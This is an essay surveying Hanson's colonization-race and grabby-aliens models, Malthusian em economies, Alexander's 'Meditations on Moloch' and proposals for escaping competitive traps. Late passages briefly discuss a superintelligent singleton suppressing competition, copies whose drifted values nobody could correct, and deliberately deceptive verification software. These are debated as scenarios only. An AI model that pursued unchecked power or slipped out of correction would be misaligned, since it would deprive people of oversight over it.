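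Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, disputes that advanced civilizations would expand by default. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources ever more efficiently. He doubts that natural selection would still drive an advanced civilization and argues, like Bradbury, that spreading out makes computing less efficient. A city-state also has plenty of energy at home. Ordinary fusion turns less than 1 percent of a star's mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the remnant left when the star dies could supply at least ten times as much.

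An efficient city-state would also be hard to see, since any light that leaks into space is waste. Ćirković therefore takes the silence as weak evidence that city-states are common. In his view, it rules out only the small subset of histories that lead to galactic empires, so there is no need for a "frantic search" for the Great Filter. He adds that city-states have been far more common than empires in human history, though he considers this his weakest argument. One weakness is that the Greek city-states planted colonies all around the Mediterranean.

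He calls the burning of the cosmic commons "almost a reductio ad absurdum for expansionism", and expects advanced civilizations to choose another course because even we, at such an early stage, can see the danger. But foreseeing a destructive race is not enough to stop it, because every colonist might prefer that nobody raced and still race once others had begun. The racers also don't need biological drives. Hanson had already remarked in 1998 that crabgrass doesn't need a sense of purpose to spread.

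A stronger reply, which Ćirković takes from an earlier author, is that efficient city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. That would supply the control that Hanson argues is missing, but it would have to work almost every time. If a thousand civilizations each had a 99.9 percent chance of permanently holding back their expansionists, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one failed. The city-states would also have to act far from home, which would make them less compact and less quiet than they are in Ćirković's model.

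### A wave that has already passed

The frontier argument also offers a way to escape the Filter. *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, which Hanson finished eleven weeks before *The Great Filter*, suggests that colonists may already have swept through our part of the universe. On his account, the main puzzle is why so many resources seem unused. He cites a survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars, in which orbiting matter blocked less than 1 percent of each star's light. This would be unsurprising if the colonization wave had already passed, because collecting most of a star's light takes too long to interest colonists in a race. The few stragglers would be too busy trying to catch up to send us messages.

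Some oases should also never be colonized, because crowding eventually gets so bad that a colony can no longer expect even one of its seeds to succeed. In the worked example, a colony launches 10,000 seeds. If all of them survived the flight and chose targets at random, settlement would stop when about one oasis in 10,000 was still unoccupied. More would remain if seeds died on the way, and fewer if they could detect which oases were empty. Our solar system would then be a rare exception, but our living in one is less surprising because a species like ours could only evolve at an oasis that colonists had missed.

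Hanson derives four predictions that astronomers could test:

- Far away there should be a "wall" of activity where the front is still advancing. If it passed us a billion years ago at the worked example's speed of 0.021c, we would now see it about 21 million light-years away, well beyond the nearest large galaxies. How bright it looked would depend on how much radiation new colonies give off.
- Nearby space should lack resources that support rapid growth, although natural processes ought to have produced them. There should be a fairly sharp cutoff, with everything above a certain growth rate missing.
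- Garbage should lie where those resources used to be, perhaps with abandoned mines and launchers. Colonists in a hurry have no reason to clean up, though good recyclers would leave less.
- There may be remains of seeds that failed in flight, and traces of their exhaust.

The missing resources look like the most useful test of whether a colonization wave has passed. Hanson's example of what colonists would take first is asteroids with a good mix of elements and plenty of starlight. Our asteroid belt is still here, so if a wave has passed, the solar system would have to be one of the untouched oases, and resources should be missing around neighbouring stars.

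These predictions could fail if a second wave of slower colonists followed the first and lived on what it had left. Hanson calculates that a second wave starting from the same place at much less than 79 percent of the first wave's speed would have covered much less than half the volume (0.79³ is about 0.49), so most of the burnt region would still look burnt. A faster second wave, or one that started elsewhere, would require a new analysis.

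Stay-put colonists, who appear in Hanson's own essay ten years later, are a more serious problem. If a few of them can fill a region with life, a wave that passed long ago should have left busy regions behind it. When he asks in 2008 whether aliens once came this way, he no longer relies on an empty wake. He suggests instead that the inhabitants might be hiding from powerful long-range weapons. *The Great Filter* is even harder to reconcile with a quiet wake, because in it Hanson expects colonists to use most of the matter and energy they can reach, to resettle any place where a colony fails, and perhaps to enclose whole stars within a million years of arriving.

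So a past wave remains possible, but only if almost nobody stayed or those who did are very well hidden, and only if no later wave came to use the leftovers. This weakens the inference from silence a little, but does not seem nearly enough to replace a filter of 10²¹.

### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* assumes the opposite about the wake. Its "grabby" civilizations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the space they hold, and keep it unless another such civilization displaces them. Hanson and his three co-authors use them to explain why humans appeared so early. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T grows as Tⁿ, so with six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlive the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most advanced life should arise much later than now.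 Grabby civilizations set a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no new civilization can appear in empty space.

In the grabby aliens model, grabby civilizations already hold an estimated 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants might meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. The model explains why we see none of them by their speed, which is more than half the speed of light. Their territory grows almost as fast as its light travels, so most civilizations close enough for us to see would already have reached us.

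The 2021 paper cites the 1998 model for how a civilization advances, but the two differ on what an unspoiled sky implies. In the grabby model, it shows that we are outside any alien territory. If the frontier instead leaves a burnt, quiet wake, we could be deep inside that territory and not know it. The two models can be reconciled if some colonists stay put behind the racers and make lasting changes that others could see, but then the wake would no longer be quiet.

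A grabby civilization's speed is harder to reconcile with a hardscrapple frontier. Seeds that fly 40 light-years at 0.9c can average half the speed of light only if each colony launches the next batch within about 36 years. If each colony waits 1,500 years, as in the worked example, seeds must fly about 1,700 light-years at a time to average the same speed. A grabby civilization must therefore grow extraordinarily fast at each stop or make long jumps, and long jumps leave fewer generations for selection to produce a hardscrapple frontier.

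The speed estimate depends on our ability to recognize alien territory from a distance. If the changes aliens make are too subtle for us to have noticed yet, they could be spreading much more slowly, which fits Hanson's stop-and-start colonists better. In that case, Hanson and his co-authors predict that the borders of alien territories cross our sky as long circular arcs, which astronomers could look for.

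## Malthusian futures after AI and "Meditations on Moloch"

Our descendants could return to subsistence even without a race to colonize space. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that a population becomes poor if it keeps growing faster than its income, and this could happen to a population that never leaves its home star. Hanson also expects this, but for different reasons from those he gives for subsistence on the frontier.

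At the leading edge, colonists who use their surplus to move faster displace everyone else. In a Malthusian future, people instead use the surplus to create more people, who then have to share the same income. Slow colonists can survive behind the front, and may be rich there, but people in a Malthusian future have nowhere to escape this pressure because the population grows wherever people are free to multiply.

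This also applies to the oases of the stay-put colonists. Easy defence keeps outsiders away, but it doesn't stop the settlers' own population from growing. A settlement that doubled every 25 years would grow a trillionfold in about a thousand years, while the wave lasts a million. The region behind the front therefore stays rich only if its settlers limit their own numbers.

### Income and population

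Hanson made the Malthusian argument in a 2009 blog post, *This is the Dream Time*. He writes that income per head has risen lately only because total income has grown faster than population. If income doubled just once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰. Our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and income would grow by that factor in about 23,000 years. After a million years, each atom would have to yield around 10²⁹³⁰ times the world's present income. People can get more value from the same matter, for example by building better computers out of it, but surely not that much more.

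This arithmetic shows only that income must nearly stop growing. A rich population of constant size could live on a constant income indefinitely. Poverty follows if some group keeps multiplying, and Hanson thinks one will unless "strong central controls" prevent it. People in rich countries now have few children, but he points to groups that grow much faster, such as Hutterites and Mormons. With eight children per couple and 25-year generations, a group doubles about every 12.5 years, faster than even today's economy.

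Such a group must also keep its children. If couples have b children and a fraction r of them continue the way of life, the group multiplies by b · r / 2 each generation. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who try to have as many children as possible. Alexander calculates that a group with 2 percent of the population and eight children per couple, against two for everyone else, would make up half the population within three generations. That is correct if every child stays, but Alexander also concedes that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, the group would multiply by 8 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.8 and shrink. Hanson's argument therefore needs the same stability across generations as his frontier does, although over enough time selection would also favor groups better at keeping their children.

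A reader of *This is the Dream Time* objected that universal freedom to reproduce is unlikely, because whoever is in charge will restrict it where it causes problems. Some regions might then be crowded and poor while others were not. This seems plausible, but a region that restricts births has to keep doing so for as long as it lasts and keep out migrants from crowded regions.

### A population that can copy itself

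Ems, human minds copied into computers, would escape both limits that hold back a human sect. An em can copy itself at once instead of taking two decades to raise a child, and the copy begins with the same skills, memories and loyalties.

Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run and its work sells for $10. Anyone who makes another copy can gain $9 an hour, so people keep making copies, and the growing supply of workers pushes the wage down towards $1. A new invention might raise the wage for a while, but copying would soon bring it down again.

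In his 2016 book about ems, Hanson expects most of them to earn barely enough to exist while working at least half their waking hours. The economy might double every month or so, mainly because the number of ems grows that fast. He places this world in a few dense cities on Earth. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a human, so a six-month trip to another planet would feel like 500 years. The era could arrive within about a century, long before any interstellar frontier, and might last only one or two calendar years.

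Those who live by their work are poor in this world, but Hanson expects most ordinary humans to live comfortably on their investments. Poor ems do not go hungry or fall ill, since most of them work and play in beautiful virtual realities. Competition for jobs has selected ems heavily, and most are copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em work. Hanson expects them to love their jobs and to think it is good to be an em.

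### Rats and fish farms

Alexander treats this kind of competition as a general problem in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Moloch is a monstrous god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going even when all its members hate it.

He imagines rats who reach an island full of food. They have time to make art until their numbers approach what the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its young die. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. Rats who have smaller litters to prevent overcrowding, or eat fewer nuts to make the supply last, die out too. The story combines both routes to subsistence, because population growth makes food scarce and selection then removes those who spend effort on anything else.

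Another of his examples doesn't depend on anyone dying. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, each earns $700, but if one farm then switches its filter off, it earns $999 and the others earn $699. No farmer has a selfish reason to run a filter, since it costs $300 a month and saves that farmer only $1.

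Alexander calls these situations multipolar traps. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance do better, and the others must follow or fall behind. Everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. Hanson's frontier fits this description, since colonists who give up luxuries for speed end up no farther ahead of rivals who have done the same. It is a trap only for colonists who wanted the luxuries, though, because those who care only about winning lose nothing they value.

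"Meditations on Moloch" cites Hanson on the dream time and on ems, but not "The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier". The similarity between the essay's rats and Hanson's colonists is not evidence that Alexander took the idea from the chapter.

### What holds competition back

Alexander thinks four things have so far stopped such traps from destroying everything people value: excess resources, physical limits, competition that happens to serve human values, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will be strong enough to compensate. Hanson's frontier lacks nearly all of these protections.

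Alexander compares our own time to the arrival of a dead whale on the sea floor, where the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat. He also writes that if a storm blew some of the rats to an empty island, they would have room to make art again. Such relief lasts only while people cannot use the plenty to get ahead. Hanson's colonists reach the equivalent of an empty island in every generation but get no rest, because they have to use its resources to gain speed.

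Physical limits protect people today because their bodies need food and sleep, and because a woman can have only about one baby every nine months. Colonists might have no bodies to exhaust and might reproduce without pregnancy. Hanson still assumes some harder limits, such as the speed of light and the end of technical progress, but these help sustain the race because they stop anyone at the centre from catching up with the front.

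Markets restrain competition in a different way. Alexander describes a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that has to please its customers and pay enough to attract workers, so its owners succeed by serving other people's values. This restraint is fragile, because the owners would no longer need to attract workers if a robot could pick coffee more cheaply. It barely exists on the frontier, because colonists win an oasis by getting there first, which requires no customers, and each colony is largely self-sufficient.

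Coordination fails once colonists are beyond the reach of any central power. Neighbours may still cooperate in threads, but only to race better.

Communities that wall themselves off from competition could be much safer in Hanson's scenario than Alexander expects. Alexander thinks they will eventually fall to foreign armies, goods or ideas, and that no galaxy will escape competition. But if settled oases are as easy to defend as Hanson assumes, such communities could last for a very long time behind the front, provided they also controlled their own numbers.

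### Two verdicts

Alexander calls Hanson's em future a nightmare, though he notes that Hanson doesn't. He fears that ems who can edit their own minds will eventually remove even the desire for art or love. Consciousness might go last, leaving a thriving economy with nobody to benefit from it, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His remedy is a "Gardener", a superintelligent machine that shares human values and permanently suppresses all competition. It would be a singleton, a single decision-making power able to prevent competition at the highest level. He thinks it is achievable because a self-improving machine might quickly get too far ahead for any rival to challenge it.

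Hanson writes in *This is the Dream Time* that our descendants will be "basically happy" near subsistence. He considers our own era strange because wealth cushions us from our mistakes, letting us act on false beliefs and follow habits that do nothing for our survival. He expects our descendants to remember it as a time when delusions drove history. He also imagines them enjoying tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the "slow stable adaptive eons" to come and tried in vain to prevent them. Five years later, in "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander accepted this description and identified himself as one of those people.

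Hanson and Alexander disagree partly about facts. Hanson's ems have friends, leisure and ordinary human feelings, because they are copies of human brains and their era is short. Alexander is describing what remains after much more editing and competition. Hanson could be right about early ems and Alexander about what comes later. In that case, we can infer little from the happiness of early ems about colonists who have been through hundreds of thousands of years of selection. Hanson does not show that happiness would motivate those colonists better than fear or pain.

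### Whether people can escape the trap

The blogger Artir Kel replied in 2015 that Alexander was too pessimistic. He argued that people are not wholly selfish, and that even a little concern for others solves many dilemmas. Most real dilemmas also repeat, which rewards cooperation. He cited studies that found no race to the bottom in air pollution or environmental certification. The fish farm owners could sign a contract that binds them only once everyone has signed, and a court could fine anyone who then switched off a filter. Kel also accused Alexander of making the problem look bigger by mixing perverse incentives with ignorance and the quirks of human biology.

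These are good points about the present, but they don't help much on the frontier. A court can only fine people it can reach, and Hanson's fugitives would be many light-years ahead of it. Altruism is also less secure there. A little of it can change the outcome among a fixed group of people, but over many generations of colonists, selection removes it if it slows them down. Competition doesn't always have this effect. Human evolution was competitive and still produced people who love and help each other, but they mostly dealt with others of similar power, whose help they needed. Kel himself set aside ems and superintelligence as problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

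In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. One of the paper's hypothetical examples is Malthusian space colonization, for which it cites Hanson's 1998 model.

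Assadi identifies three possible ways out: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) · P(no strong coordination, given no world government) · P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these at 70, 70 and 50 percent would have to accept a probability of at least 24.5 percent, before allowing for the chance of extinction. Assadi gives no figures, and uses the formula to show how confident a person must be about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

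A world government would need to last, and Assadi points out that even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left. A million years would, however, cover all of Hanson's forecast. Advanced AI might make such stability possible, because machines could preserve complex values and their owners could reset any machines whose values drifted. This could weaken Hanson's argument about distance, because a central power would not have to send threats after its colonists if every seed carried a machine that enforced the rules. But the control would have to work nearly every time, as with Ćirković's city-states.

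Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved over by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones, and they did the monitoring themselves. Colonists could hardly do the same when news of a neighbour's cheating takes years to arrive. Assadi mentions a possible substitute, "treaty bots" that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement, but doubts that the builders could trust one another. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking nuclear warheads and make it cheat while looking innocent. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

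Defence can remove the need to coordinate. Before ships could reach remote islands such as the Andamans, hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life because no farmers could compete with them. Hanson's settled oases have a similar advantage, but the race continues because the colonists are competing for places that nobody holds yet. A strong defence would protect the colonists who stay put, but it would not give them a share of those unclaimed places or change life at the leading edge.

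### Values that cannot wait

Shulman's plan to race first and live later works only for values that people can postpone. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete in the long run. He argues that even if engineers learn to make AI do what its makers intend, values such as beauty, consciousness and the prevention of suffering may be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" values, meaning growth and power pursued for their own sake.

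Colonists could probably postpone the pursuit of beauty until the race is over, but preventing suffering is harder to postpone. If the fastest colonies ran on minds that suffered, colonists who cared about this would have to refuse to use such minds during the race itself. If that refusal reduced each batch of seeds by a tenth, they would slowly drop out of the leading edge, like the lineage in the worked example that devotes 10 percent to luxuries. Nobody knows whether cruelty really is efficient, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

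A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about the locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, but added that serious countermeasures would be necessary if combat in space did not favor defense strongly enough. It makes sense that so much depends on defense, because locusts who can conquer occupied oases, and not just claim empty ones, may take everything.

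Carlsmith has also worried about the opposite danger, that people anxious to control the future could end up like Stalin. Alexander sees the same trade-off between tyranny and traps in ordinary politics. He argues that an absolute monarch is at least free from all competition, but readers replied that monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal. A machine might not need generals, but a singleton spread across many stars would need its distant copies to stay loyal, and if its values were slightly wrong, nobody could correct them.

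Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, because it would have no rivals. Assadi therefore urges great caution about creating a world government, and suggests that promoting coordination among many parties may be safer. Hanson has also suggested that a world government might slowly rot without competition, as old firms and software systems do. If that happened after it had settled thousands of stars, the race it was meant to prevent could start from all of them at once.
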